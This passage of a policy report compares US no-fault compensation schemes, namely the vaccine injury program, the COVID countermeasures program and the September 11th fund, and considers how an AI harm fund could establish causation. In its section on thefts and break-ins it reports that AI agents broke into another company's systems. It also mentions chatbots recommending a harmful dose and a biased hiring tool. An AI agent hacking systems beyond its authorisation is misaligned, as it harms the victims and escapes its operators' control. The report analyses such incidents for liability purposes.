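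The program's funding also gives companies little incentive to make vaccines safer. Every covered vaccine carries an excise tax of $0.75 for each disease it prevents, as Rizek (2025), an HRSA official, explains in the presentation *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*. The tax on the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is therefore $2.25. A company that made a safer version would pay the same tax, whereas nuclear insurers at least adjust their premiums for a plant's operating record. In the 1990s, American manufacturers did replace the old DTP vaccine with one that had fewer side effects, but this was well before *Bruesewitz* settled whether companies could be sued over a vaccine's design.

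### What the program has paid, and how long it takes

By August 1, 2026, people had filed 30,096 petitions. The program had found 13,310 of them compensable and dismissed 13,360. It had paid out just over $5.6 billion, including $5.02 billion to petitioners and about $650 million to their lawyers. Lawyers received about 11% of the payments, compared with the 41% that went to legal and other expenses after Three Mile Island. But the 11% excludes the cost of the government's lawyers, the medical reviewers and the special masters.

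Overall, about as many petitioners have won as lost, but the share who win has risen sharply. KFF calculates that the program found 28% of petitions compensable in the decade to 2015, and 77% in the decade after. One likely reason is that HHS added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections to the table in 2017. These injuries are usually less serious than the ones Congress had in mind in 1986, and the average award has fallen from about $780,000 in fiscal year 1998 to about $138,000 in 2025.

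For petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, the program compensated about two people for every million vaccine doses distributed. This differs from the true rate of injury because some injured people never file, and many of those who settled may not have been injured by a vaccine.

Claimants may leave the program after 240 days, but petitions take two to three years on average. Rizek reports that this is still faster than other injury claims. At the end of September 2025, more than 3,400 petitions were pending, or about 425 for each of the eight special masters the law allows. People filed 62% more petitions in fiscal year 2025 than ten years earlier. The Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act, a bill last introduced in the 2022–2023 session, would have added special masters and raised the $250,000 limits with inflation, but Congress did not pass it.

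### The stricter program for COVID-19 vaccines

People who believe a COVID-19 vaccine injured them must apply to a different program, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 2005 for injuries from vaccines, drugs and other products used in public health emergencies. COVAX, the international effort that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, had its own no-fault fund.

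The countermeasures program has no special masters and no hearings. HHS employees decide each claim from the documents. An applicant who loses can ask HHS to reconsider but cannot appeal to a court. Applicants need "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused their injury unless the injury is on an official table, and COVID-19 vaccines do not yet have one.

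| | Vaccine program | Countermeasures program |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special master | HHS staff |
| Time to file an injury claim | 3 years from first symptom | 1 year from receiving the product |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Claimant's legal fees | Usually paid by the program | Not paid |
| Appeal to a court | Yes | No |
| Source of money | Tax on vaccines | Money Congress votes for |
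| Eligible share of decided claims | 50% | 2% |

By June 1, 2026, the program had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Of the 7,407 decided claims involving COVID-19 products, it had found 109 eligible. Another 6,756 claims of all kinds were awaiting a decision. The program accepted that 14 people had suffered covered injuries but paid them nothing because they had no expenses it could reimburse. KFF found that about three-quarters of the program's payments were under $10,000.

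The strict standard of proof explains only some of these denials. Of the 7,855 people the program turned down, 73% had missed the deadline or failed to send the required medical records. A lawyer could have prevented many of these mistakes, but the program does not pay for lawyers. Even among the claims it judged on medical grounds, the program found only 8% eligible.

The two programs also attract different claims, so their rules may not fully explain the gap in their success rates. Lawyers in the vaccine program have a reason to turn away hopeless cases because they may not get paid for them. Still, both programs are no-fault schemes, and the gap is very large. Removing the need to prove fault helps only people who would otherwise have failed for lack of that proof. It does not help someone who cannot prove causation, misses a one-year deadline or cannot find a lawyer.

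Moving COVID-19 vaccines into the main program would give claimants better terms, but Congress would first have to tax those vaccines. Moving the roughly 11,000 claims over them as well would more than quadruple the number of pending petitions unless Congress also allowed more special masters.

### How the program handled autism

The largest dispute over causation began after reports, later found to be false, linked the MMR vaccine to autism. In fiscal years 2002 to 2004, people filed 4,764 petitions, more than in the previous ten years combined. Most alleged that vaccines had caused a child's autism, and deciding each of these separately would have meant hearing the same scientific arguments thousands of times.

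In 2002 the special masters set up the Omnibus Autism Proceeding, which used a few test cases to examine general theories of how vaccines might cause autism. Some families argued that the MMR vaccine caused autism in combination with thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative in other vaccines. Others blamed thimerosal alone. Three special masters each heard one test case on each theory. They rejected the first theory in 2009 and the second in 2010, and the families who appealed lost.

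The program then dismissed thousands of the remaining petitions. It made 4,342 dismissals in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, about a third of the total in its history. Families had waited up to ten years and received nothing, but they did get a hearing on the evidence before special masters who could have ruled for them. The test favors claimants in close cases, but the special masters did not find these cases close.

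### Pressure to change the tables

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office, wants the program to recognize more injuries, including autism, though there is still no credible evidence that vaccines cause it. Some of his allies want to add as many as 300 conditions to the table. In 2025 Kennedy called the program a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption" and promised to overhaul it. The program does have delays, but KFF notes that Kennedy offered no evidence of corruption.

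The Secretary can change the table without Congress, but must give an expert commission at least 90 days to review a proposal and the public 180 days to comment. Opponents can then challenge the final rule in court, and they have some reason for confidence. In March 2026, a federal judge blocked key parts of Kennedy's changes to the childhood vaccine schedule after finding that HHS had broken the law in reshaping a different advisory committee.

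Kennedy has more freedom over the countermeasures program, where the law lets him change the covered injuries without an expert commission or public comment. Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* reports that HHS has announced plans for a COVID-19 injury table. HHS scheduled the proposal for November 2026 and the end of public comment for January 2027. A careful table could help people with recognized injuries, such as the heart inflammation that some COVID-19 vaccines occasionally cause. But the health lawyer Richard Hughes IV worries that Kennedy could make a "scientifically unsound table decision and then argue that no court can review it."

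In October 2026 HHS also opened a clinic to study and treat people who report health problems after vaccination. HHS proposed paying doctors who report suspected injuries to a national database, according to *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial*, a policy update from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, adds that electronic health records will have to capture such events. These steps will probably produce many more reports, but a report shows only that someone fell ill after a vaccine. In 2006, the program's expert commission ranked this kind of data near the bottom of its list of evidence for changing the table.

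Political pressure can also narrow the table. In January 2021, at the end of the first Trump administration, HHS issued a rule removing shoulder injuries. The Biden administration rescinded it, but people filed 2,057 petitions that fiscal year, up from 1,192 the year before, probably in part to claim before the rule took effect.

### How long the money would last

The fund is currently healthy. It held $4.66 billion at the end of September 2025, and over the previous year it took in $363 million and spent $314 million. More of that income came from interest on its investments than from the vaccine tax.

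That balance would cover about 18,600 payments of $250,000. The CDC estimates that 1 in 31 American eight-year-olds has autism, or roughly 116,000 children for each year of births. If HHS added autism to the table and all of them qualified, the fund could pay $250,000 to about one in six of them. Many would not qualify, because their symptoms would have to begin within the period the table set. But $250,000 is only the limit for pain and suffering, and the fund would also have to pay for lifelong care. When HHS adds an injury, the law also gives people two years to file claims for injuries from the previous eight years, so claims from many birth years could arrive together.

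Paying 116,000 children $250,000 each would cost $29 billion a year, and the tax now raises $131 million. To raise that much, Congress would have to increase the tax from $0.75 to about $166 per disease, which would add nearly $500 to the price of an MMR shot. Otherwise the fund could run out. Under the tax code, the government owes claimants nothing beyond what the fund holds, and if money runs short, the program pays them in the order their cases finish. The man with Guillain-Barré syndrome could win his case and then have to wait for new tax revenue behind everyone whose case ended before his.

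## What did the September 11th fund show about paying victims after the event?

Unlike the vaccine program, the original September 11th Victim Compensation Fund could not run out of money, because Congress agreed to pay whatever the awards came to. But Congress made that promise only after the attacks, so victims depended on what it chose to offer.

### A fund attached to an airline rescue

On September 22, 2001, the president signed a law meant mainly to keep the airlines in business. One senator had warned that without it every American carrier would probably stop flying within days. The law gave airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also capped their liability to victims at their existing insurance coverage and sent all suits over the crashes to one federal court in New York.

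The same law created the fund, and taxpayers paid for all of it. People who filed a claim gave up the right to sue over the attacks, except against anyone who had knowingly taken part in the plot. In *The Special Master's Report on the September 11th Victims Compensation Fund*, the law professor Sebok (2004) explains that Congress was unsure whether the airlines had been negligent and did not trust the courts to decide. As a compromise, it left families free to sue but gave them a strong reason not to.

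The Attorney General chose Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who worked without pay, to run the fund as special master. The law barred him from considering whether anyone had been careless, and nobody could appeal his awards to a court. He could pay only for deaths and physical injuries, and only if the victim had been on one of the planes or at a crash site. Survivors had to have been at the site within 12 hours of the crash, or within 96 hours if they were rescue workers, according to *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*, a history written for Congress (Szymendera, 2024).

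### Two families and one formula

Congress told Feinberg to base each award on the family's own losses, but gave him only 120 days to decide a completed claim, so he published a standard formula. The fund's *Victim Compensation Fund Frequently Asked Questions* (2004) sets out the formula step by step.

Suppose two men died at 35. Both lived in New York with their wives and had no children. One earned $225,000 a year and had $1.5 million of life insurance. The other earned $25,000 and had no insurance.

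The fund took each man's pay, subtracted income tax, and added the value of his job benefits. Unless the family had better figures, it assumed a pension contribution of 4% of pay and health insurance worth $2,400. It subtracted 3% for the risk of unemployment. It then subtracted what he would have spent on himself, since his widow would not have had that money. Using national spending data, it estimated this at 12.5% for the high earner and 26.7% for the low earner.

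Next, the fund projected the loss over the rest of his working life, another 25 years for a man of 35. It assumed his pay would grow by 6.4% in the first year and more slowly as he aged, down to 3% from age 52. It discounted future earnings by 4.2% a year, because a family that receives money early can invest it. Growth slightly outweighs the discount in this case, so the losses over 25 years are worth about 27 times the first year's loss. The fund used men's career lengths and pay growth for women too, which raised their awards.

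The fund then added a standard $250,000 for each person who died, plus $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependent, to cover non-economic losses such as pain and grief. Feinberg chose $250,000 because federal programs paid roughly that much when a soldier or police officer died on duty. He used the same amount for every death because he saw no way to decide that one victim had suffered more than another. Finally, the fund subtracted compensation from other sources, such as life insurance, in a step called the collateral-source offset.

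| | High earner | Low earner |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay | $225,000 | $25,000 |
| Pay after tax | $156,600 | $22,400 |
| With benefits, less unemployment risk | $163,000 | $25,000 |
| Less his own spending | $142,600 | $18,300 |
| Lost earnings over 25 years (approximate) | $3.85 million | $0.5 million |
| Standard non-economic sum | $0.35 million | $0.35 million |
| Total loss | $4.2 million | $0.85 million |
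| Life insurance deducted | $1.5 million | None |
| Award | $2.7 million | $0.85 million |

The first man earned nine times as much as the second, but his widow's award is only about three times as large, partly because of the standard sum and partly because of the offset. The offset mainly saves taxpayers money. It does not make the two widows more equal, because the first also keeps her insurance money and ends up with $4.2 million. If the second man had bought a $300,000 policy, his widow's award would have fallen to about $550,000, and she would have been hardly better off than without the policy.

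The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *Claim Summaries* include an award for a 36-year-old project manager who earned $231,000 and left a spouse and one dependent. The family received $3,481,491 after the fund deducted $939,680.

The standard formula did not count pay above $231,000, a level only the top 2% of earners exceeded. Families could ask for more at a hearing, and many did. A few sued, arguing that Feinberg had imposed an unlawful cap. A federal appeals court held in 2003 that the law did not allow a cap but that he had not imposed one. The largest award for a death was $7.1 million. For some families, the offset for insurance and pension money would have reduced the award to nothing, so Feinberg used his discretion to pay every family at least $250,000.

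### What the fund paid

The fund paid $7.049 billion in 33 months, according to Feinberg, Biros and colleagues in *Final Report of the Special Master for the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund* (2004). It paid $5.996 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and $1.053 billion to 2,680 injured people. The average award was $2.08 million for a death and about $393,000 for an injury. Offsets for other compensation reduced the total by $2.9 billion, or 29%. The fund did not deduct gifts from charities, partly because donors might otherwise have waited to give until it had finished paying.

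Families had little trouble proving a death, and only 88 of 2,968 death claims ended without an award. Injured people did much worse, with 1,755 of their 4,435 claims failing or lapsing. They had to show that they had been at the site within the required time and that the attacks had caused their injury. About half of those who succeeded had asthma or another breathing problem.

Claimants received their money an average of 261 days after submitting the form, compared with two to three years in the vaccine program. Running the fund cost $86.9 million, or 1.2% of what it paid. That figure excludes about $7.2 million of work that Feinberg and his firm donated, and whatever claimants paid their own lawyers. Even so, the cost was very low. The fund did not have to investigate fault, and medical experts were not needed to establish why someone in the towers had died.

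Among families of the dead who might otherwise have sued, 97% chose the fund. Feinberg and colleagues were proudest of this result. They credit it partly to the staff, who contacted families, pointed out evidence that would raise an award, and published sample calculations so that people could estimate how much they would receive. The fund also held 3,962 official hearings and meetings, where families could talk about the person they had lost without an opposing lawyer questioning them.

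But Congress had also made lawsuits less attractive by limiting the airlines' liability. The 97% figure shows that families preferred a generous fund to a weakened right to sue. They might have chosen differently if they could have sued for everything an airline had, or if the fund had paid less.

### What other victims received

The fund was only one source of money after the attacks. Dixon and Stern (2004) counted $38.1 billion from all sources in *Compensating the Victims of 9/11*, a study for the research organization RAND that concentrated on the World Trade Center. Insurers paid $19.6 billion, governments $15.8 billion and charities $2.7 billion, while the courts had not yet awarded anything.

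| Group | Received from all sources | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians who died or had serious injuries | $8.7 billion | Government (69%) |
| Emergency responders who died or had serious injuries | $1.9 billion | Government (about 75%) |
| Businesses | $23.3 billion | Insurance (about 75%) |
| Residents, workers, and people with emotional or dust-related injuries | About $3.5 billion | Government |

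Civilian victims received an average of $3.1 million each. Responders received about $1.1 million more than civilians with similar economic losses, and charities supplied about a quarter of the responders' money. Some of the people Dixon and Stern interviewed thought that workers and small businesses should have received a larger share.

Sebok took up this complaint in a second article, *The Post-September 11 Compensation of Different Victim Groups* (2004). Workers who lost their jobs had done worst, and New Yorkers who had breathed the dust had received little. He thought that if the government had a fixed amount to spend, it should perhaps have paid the fund's claimants somewhat less and these groups more. Congress had never weighed the different groups' needs against each other, because it had designed the fund to keep a particular set of people from suing the airlines.

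### Should every family have received the same amount?

Linking awards to earnings caused much bitterness. Feinberg and colleagues report that firefighters' widows asked why their husbands' lives were worth less than a stockbroker's. Families with life insurance complained that they got less than neighbors who had spent the money on vacations and cars instead.

Awards rose with earnings, but far less than proportionately. Families of victims who had earned less than $25,000 a year received about $1.1 million on average, and families of those who had earned over $4 million received about $6.4 million.

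After calculating all these awards, Feinberg concluded that Congress would probably do better to pay everyone the same amount. Officials would only have to decide who was eligible, which would be quicker, and families would have less reason to resent one another. He admitted that this was rough justice, since the same check would mean far more to a waiter's family than to a banker's. He also thought that if the payment was modest, such as $250,000, families should remain free to sue.

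Sebok replied that equal payments would probably have made the fund much less successful. He argued that Congress would never have approved $2 million for every death, and that a smaller sum would not have persuaded most families to give up their lawsuits. The airlines would then have faced the suits that the fund was meant to prevent. He also thought the hearings had been worth holding, because they gave grieving people some of what they would have wanted from a trial.

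Dividing the same $5.996 billion equally would have given each family $2.08 million at no extra cost. The median award was $1.68 million, so more than half the families would have gained. Those losing out would mostly have been the families of high earners, who could also have claimed the largest damages in court. A flat payment of $250,000 per death would have cost only $720 million, but nearly every family would have received less than it did.

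The disagreement is therefore largely about what such a fund is for. A fund meant to replace lawsuits has to offer each family close to what it might win in court, which is more when the victim earned more. Feinberg's case for equal payments is much stronger if the fund is meant to support people after a disaster. Congress tried to do both, and the resulting system kept families out of court but left many of them feeling insulted. Any AI fund that asked victims to give up their lawsuits would face the same pressure to pay high earners more.

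Dixon and Stern point out that a flat payment has another advantage, because high earners would know they had to insure the rest of their income themselves. Sebok worried that people who expected the government to cover their full losses after the next attack might not buy terrorism insurance.

### The illnesses that came later

The first fund stopped taking claims in December 2003. By then, many people who had cleared debris from the sites, or lived and worked nearby, had breathed toxic dust but didn't yet know how it would affect them. Congress reopened the fund in 2011 for people who had become ill. It extended the period of exposure the fund covered from a few days to almost nine months, ending on May 30, 2002, and included some people who had lived or worked near the World Trade Center.

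This time Congress limited spending to $2.775 billion, including the fund's own costs, and required the second fund to stop taking claims in October 2016. Because the money might not cover every award, the fund had to pay each claimant only part of an award during its first five years and the rest in the sixth. In 2015 Congress extended the deadline by several years and added $4.6 billion. Rules published in the Federal Register (2016) required the fund to pay eligible people in full, but limited some of new claimants' compensation for future losses. In 2019 Congress removed the spending limit and moved the deadline to October 2090.

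By the end of 2025, the fund had received more than 105,000 claims and awarded $16.88 billion to over 71,000 people, according to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). The awards total more than twice what the first fund paid and six times what Congress set aside in 2011. More people have now died of illnesses linked to the attacks than died on the day itself. New claims rose from about 700 a month in 2024 to 900 a month in 2025.

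The second fund has to address whether the attacks caused a particular person's illness, a question the first could mostly avoid. It relies on a list of conditions kept by a separate federal health program. A claimant's condition must usually be on that list, and the program must find that exposure at the sites was probably a significant factor in it. Officials judge this partly by how long the person was there and what they were doing. According to Szymendera, during the first four days someone doing search and rescue at the World Trade Center needed at least 4 hours there, while someone who merely passed through Lower Manhattan, and was not caught in the dust cloud, needed at least 20. Officials look individually at people who fall short.

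The original list of covered illnesses contained no cancers. Members of Congress asked for a review in September 2011, and a year later the health program added more than 60 types of cancer, followed by prostate cancer in 2013. Government auditors found that the program had considered whether exposures at the sites were associated with each type, but not how likely a given exposure was to cause it. Scientists the auditors consulted thought this approach was reasonable, because the data did not allow much more and the program would still assess each patient.

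The presidential commission on nuclear accidents had rejected a similar approach in 1990 as too expensive. Prostate cancer is common among older men who were never near the sites, so the fund must be paying for some cancers that the dust did not cause. It also pays people who got cancer from the dust but could never have proved it in court. The fund estimates that more than 400,000 people may have been exposed in New York alone. Congress can afford to be generous to this group because its size is known and cannot grow. An industry that paid for every common cancer among its customers would have no such limit on its costs.

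Claimants must also prove that they were at the sites, which is getting harder. After more than two decades, people have lost pay records and forgotten dates, and some of their employers have closed. The fund has asked city agencies, police departments, unions and the Red Cross for lists of people who were there, and it helps claimants work out which documents might count. Officials could have spared many claimants this trouble by registering people in 2001 and 2002, when people still remembered where they had been. People harmed by an AI product years after using it would have a similar problem unless somebody had kept records of who used which version.

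The fund's closing date also caused harm, because someone who fell ill from the dust in 2005 had to wait six years for Congress to reopen the fund. Price-Anderson at least requires a court to plan for late illnesses when money is short, whereas the vaccine program's three-year deadline can pass before anyone suspects the vaccine. The second September 11th fund usually gives people two years to file from when they learned, or should have learned, that they had a covered illness. If officials add a condition to the covered list, people who have it get another two years.

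### Why nobody can count on a fund like this

Disasters are fairly common in the United States, but RAND (2016) notes that special compensation programs are much less common. Congress did not open the 2001 fund to victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing or the 1993 World Trade Center attack.

Feinberg found this hard to justify. He rejected the argument that the victims deserved more because foreign terrorists had attacked them on American soil, since that was equally true in 1993. He also doubted that protecting the airlines required a fund, because Congress could have limited their liability without one. "It is not the victims that justify the Fund," he wrote. He thought the grief of the whole country justified it, and he compared that grief to the reaction to Pearl Harbor.

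National grief explains the first fund fairly well, but it is not much help to future victims. They may lose just as much without causing national grief if they die one at a time, if the public dislikes them, or if their injuries appear after news coverage has faded. The history of the illnesses caused by the dust shows how much work it can take to get Congress to act, even for people the public admires.

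Some people proposed passing a law in advance that would create a similar fund whenever the Secretary of State certified a foreign terrorist attack, so that Congress could settle the terms calmly. Feinberg saw the appeal but thought it "probably unwise" to set up such a program without another event as shocking as the September 11th attacks. His objection is mainly to promising very large public payments to a few people in advance. It applies less to a fund that an industry pays for, or one that pays everyone modest and equal amounts.

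Waiting until after the event does let lawmakers see what kind of disaster they need to cover. When Congress created the September 11th fund in 2001, it knew roughly who had died and where. An AI fund created in advance would have to define the injuries it covers before some of them had occurred, and might leave out the most important ones.

No airline had paid premiums into the fund beforehand, so the fund could not reward careful airlines with lower premiums. It depended entirely on the federal government's ability to tax and borrow. In 2001 the government could absorb a $7 billion bill without much difficulty. If a disaster wrecked the economy or disabled the government, victims might receive very little, even if the whole country sympathized with them.

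## Which AI harms could a fund recognize and pay for?

To establish causation, the staff of an AI fund would have to decide for each claim whether an AI system did what the claimant alleges and whether the claimant would have suffered the same loss without it. They could often answer the first question from good records of what the system did. For the second, they would usually need figures on how often the same harm happens to people who never used the system.

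Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that the right liability rule depends on the type of harm. The right rules for a fund also depend on the type of harm, because a car crash leaves very different evidence from a lost job.

| Harm | Who claims | What event | Was AI involved? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car crash | Injured person or family | A collision | Car's records usually show it | Rarely in doubt |
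| Medical AI error | Patient or family | A wrong or missed diagnosis | Hospital records usually show it | Often unclear, because the patient was already ill |
| Death linked to a chatbot | Family | Weeks or months of conversation | Chat logs usually show it | Very hard to tell |
| Fraud or hacking with AI | Person or firm that lost money or data | A theft or break-in | Often unknown | Often unclear, because criminals have other tools |
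| Biased decision | Rejected applicant | A refusal | Only the employer or lender may know | Clear for a group, rarely for one person |
| Unemployment | Worker | A layoff, or a job never offered | Often disputed | Almost impossible to tell |

### Crashes and medical errors

A person hurt by a self-driving car knows it at once, and the car's records can show whether software was driving. A fund could pay everyone injured while the software was in control, without asking whether the software made a mistake. No-fault car insurance, which twelve states have by Haykel's count, works on a similar principle.

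Scholars have been proposing funds for these crashes for more than a decade. Schroll (2015), in *Splitting the Bill*, suggested a national insurance fund, and RAND (2022) gathered views from interested groups on national and state versions of no-fault insurance. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, describe a proposal by the legal scholar Pearl that would let victims choose between a fund and the courts. The fund would pay full compensation for deaths and injuries but nothing for property damage. Carmakers that joined would have to share data and help improve designs.

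Crashes are harder to classify when a human and a computer share the driving. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury found in August 2025 that Tesla was partly liable for a death in a 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Haykel reports that no American jury had previously held a carmaker liable for an Autopilot crash. The verdict on Tesla's share of the blame took six years. A fund would not have to divide the blame, but it would need a rule on whether crashes involving assisted driving qualify. If they do, the fund will pay for many crashes that inattentive drivers caused.

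Logue would make the companies that build and deploy AI systems pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of those systems, regardless of fault, including injuries from medical AI, robots and vehicles. One of Logue's reasons is that health and disability insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products, so consumers have no financial reason to avoid them.

Injuries from medical AI are harder to identify, because patients were ill before anyone used it. Doctors, hospitals and manufacturers also share responsibility for its use. Chan, a lawyer at Canada's justice department, warns that patients may struggle to get any compensation unless the law has a principled way to divide that responsibility. A fund would remove this problem because patients would not have to prove who was to blame, but they would still have to show that an error affected their health.

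Suppose an AI tool misses a cancer on a scan, and a doctor finds it a year later. With early treatment, 70 of every 100 such patients survive, and with late treatment 50 do. Of the 50 who die after a missed scan, 30 would have died anyway and 20 died because of the delay. Each family can show only a 40% chance that the error caused the death, so all 50 families would get nothing if the fund required proof that the error more likely than not caused it. The fund could instead pay each family 40% of a full award. If all full awards were equal, this would cost the same as fully paying only the 20 families whose relatives died because of the delay, without anyone having to identify them. The presidential commission on nuclear accidents considered such partial payments for radiation victims.

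### Deaths linked to chatbots

A family that blames a chatbot for a suicide may have unusually detailed evidence, because the logs can contain every message the chatbot sent and when it was sent. But the logs cannot show what the person would have done without those messages. People who discuss suicide with a chatbot are often already at risk, so a higher death rate among them than among other users wouldn't prove that the chatbot made things worse.

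Researchers might learn more by comparing versions of a model. If a company changed how its model responded to people in distress, and the rate of self-harm then fell among its users but stayed the same among other people, this would be fairly good evidence that the old version had done harm, though it would not show which users had been harmed.

The woman whose chatbot recommended too much painkiller would have a much easier claim. The chat log contains the dose it recommended, a blood test may show how much she took, and a healthy liver rarely fails within a week without a cause such as an overdose. A fund for chatbot injuries could therefore accept claims for some physical injuries fairly readily while struggling with suicides and mental illness.

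### Thefts and break-ins

A fund could pay fraud victims even if nobody knew whose AI model the thief had used. Each EU country, for example, must have a body that compensates people hit by unidentified vehicles. But a hit-and-run victim can at least show that a vehicle was involved, while many fraud victims could not show that AI was. If most criminals come to use AI for something, even just editing their emails, a fund for AI-assisted fraud would become a fund for fraud in general.

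The victim of one major break-in did know whose AI was responsible. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full record of the agents' actions and computing power worth $100 million. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in late July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

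In September a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order against further hacking, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

A fund could have paid Hugging Face without waiting for a court to decide whether OpenAI was at fault. It would still have had to get the agents' records to find out what they took or damaged, and then calculate the loss in dollars. It would also have needed a rule for people whose data the agents might have seen but who had lost nothing so far.

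### Biased decisions and lost jobs

Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,000 qualified women and picks 150 for interviews, when a fair tool would have picked those 150 and 50 more. An auditor can show that the tool denied 50 women an interview, but can't identify them among the 850 it rejected. Each rejected woman has about a 6% chance of being one of the 50, and none can show that an interview would have led to a job. Many will never learn that software rejected them.

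A fund could pay all 850 a small sum, but only after someone had audited the tool and shown it was biased. By then the employer's responsibility would be fairly clear, and discrimination law would be a better remedy because a court can order the employer to stop using the tool.

Someone who loses a job to AI has an even weaker claim. An employer may blame AI for layoffs caused by poor sales, or say nothing about AI when it was the main reason. Replacing workers with software is also generally legal. And if a fund paid only workers displaced by AI, it would refuse someone with the same bills whose employer moved abroad. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) treats this as a problem for new social insurance. That seems right, because social insurance can help unemployed people without first establishing which technology replaced them.

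### Two draft injury tables

The vaccine program can use a table for Guillain-Barré syndrome because officials can count doses and know how common the syndrome is without a shot, and because a six-week limit excludes most coincidental cases.

Automated driving has much the same advantages. Companies can count the miles their cars drive, governments already collect crash figures for human drivers, and most injuries occur within seconds of a crash. A table might look like this, with time limits chosen only for illustration.

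| Injury | The fund presumes it is covered if | The fund can refuse if |
|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury in a collision | Software was driving at any point in the 30 seconds before impact | The claimant caused the crash on purpose |
| Neck or back pain without a fracture | The same, and a doctor recorded it within 7 days | Medical records show the same pain before the crash |
| Injury from sudden braking or swerving | Software braked or swerved, and a doctor recorded the injury within 3 days | The car's records show no such movement |

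The 30-second rule covers cases in which the software handed control back to a human just before the crash. Back pain needs a stricter rule than broken bones because so many people have back pain for other reasons.

Harms from chatbots would be much harder for a fund to recognize. Two people who use the same chatbot for an hour may have completely different conversations, so hours of use don't measure exposure the way a dose does. The company may also change the model from one month to the next. Any harm to the user's mental health can build up over a long time, so the fund would have no natural time limit to apply.

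| Injury | The fund presumes it is covered if | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | The person used the chatbot in the previous 30 days | Almost every regular user who dies by suicide qualifies |
| Suicide | The chatbot encouraged it in the previous 7 days | Someone has to read and judge the conversations |
| Psychosis | A doctor first diagnosed it within 6 months of heavy use | The illness may have caused the heavy use |

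Suppose 100 million people regularly use a chatbot, and 14 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year without it, roughly the American rate. That is 14,000 deaths a year. If the chatbot caused another 200, a fund using the first rule would pay for about 14,200 deaths, and the chatbot would have caused only one in 71 of them. The equivalent share for Guillain-Barré syndrome and flu shots is about one in two.

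The second rule is more accurate, but it gives up the main advantage of a table, which is that officials can apply it without arguing about each case. These claims would fit better under something like the *Althen* test, which the vaccine program uses for injuries that are not on its table. Claimants could use the logs to help show a sequence of cause and effect and when the person's condition changed. An expert would still have to explain, with supporting evidence, how such conversations can lead someone to suicide.

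### What companies would have to record

To decide a claim, a fund would need to know which version of the model the user had, what instructions the company had given the model, and what the user and the model wrote. If the model could also take actions, the fund would need a log of each action and whether the user had approved it. For a claim involving a car, it would need records of whether a person or the software was driving.

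Companies would have to keep all this for as long as people could file claims. The vaccine program allows three years to file, so if a chatbot company deleted conversations after a month, most of its injured users would have no evidence by the deadline. But a three-year archive of people's most private conversations would be dangerous. Companies could instead give users copies in a form that a fund could check for alterations. This would not help people who lose their copies, or anyone harmed through a model that criminals run on their own computers.

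Incident reports can help show how common a harm is. Haykel wants the federal government to collect reports of failures by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The reports would be of limited use unless companies also disclosed how often people used each system. Forty reports of dangerous medical advice would be alarming after 10,000 health conversations and much less so after 10 million. Researchers would also need to know how often people make the same mistakes after using a search engine or asking a friend.

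These records describe how a system behaved, but that may not be enough to prevent the next accident. The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are looking into the Hugging Face break-in. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who concentrate on the model's behavior may end up building OpenAI's defense for it. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to examine how the company designed the agents' environment and what its managers decided. A no-fault fund would leave that investigation to others.

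### What injured people can already claim

An American injured by AI can sue for negligence or, if the court accepts that software is a product, for a defect. Europeans will soon have a clearer right under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault and covers software, including AI. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith.

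The directive covers more kinds of loss than the old rules, including psychological harm and property damage of any amount, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. People claiming for damaged property will no longer have to bear the first €500 themselves (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Consumers can also claim for lost data (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). A company that still controls the software can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to provide a security update.

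If the woman with liver damage lived in Germany and had used a chatbot released after the deadline, she would have to show that the chatbot was less safe than the public is entitled to expect and that this caused her injury. She could ask the court to make the company disclose evidence in a form she could understand. If the technology made a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, but she could show that it was likely, the court could presume it and leave the company to disprove it. This is a big improvement on proving carelessness, though she would still need a lawyer and a solvent defendant.

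The company might also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Companies may often argue this when an AI system fails in a new way. Countries can depart from this defense, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

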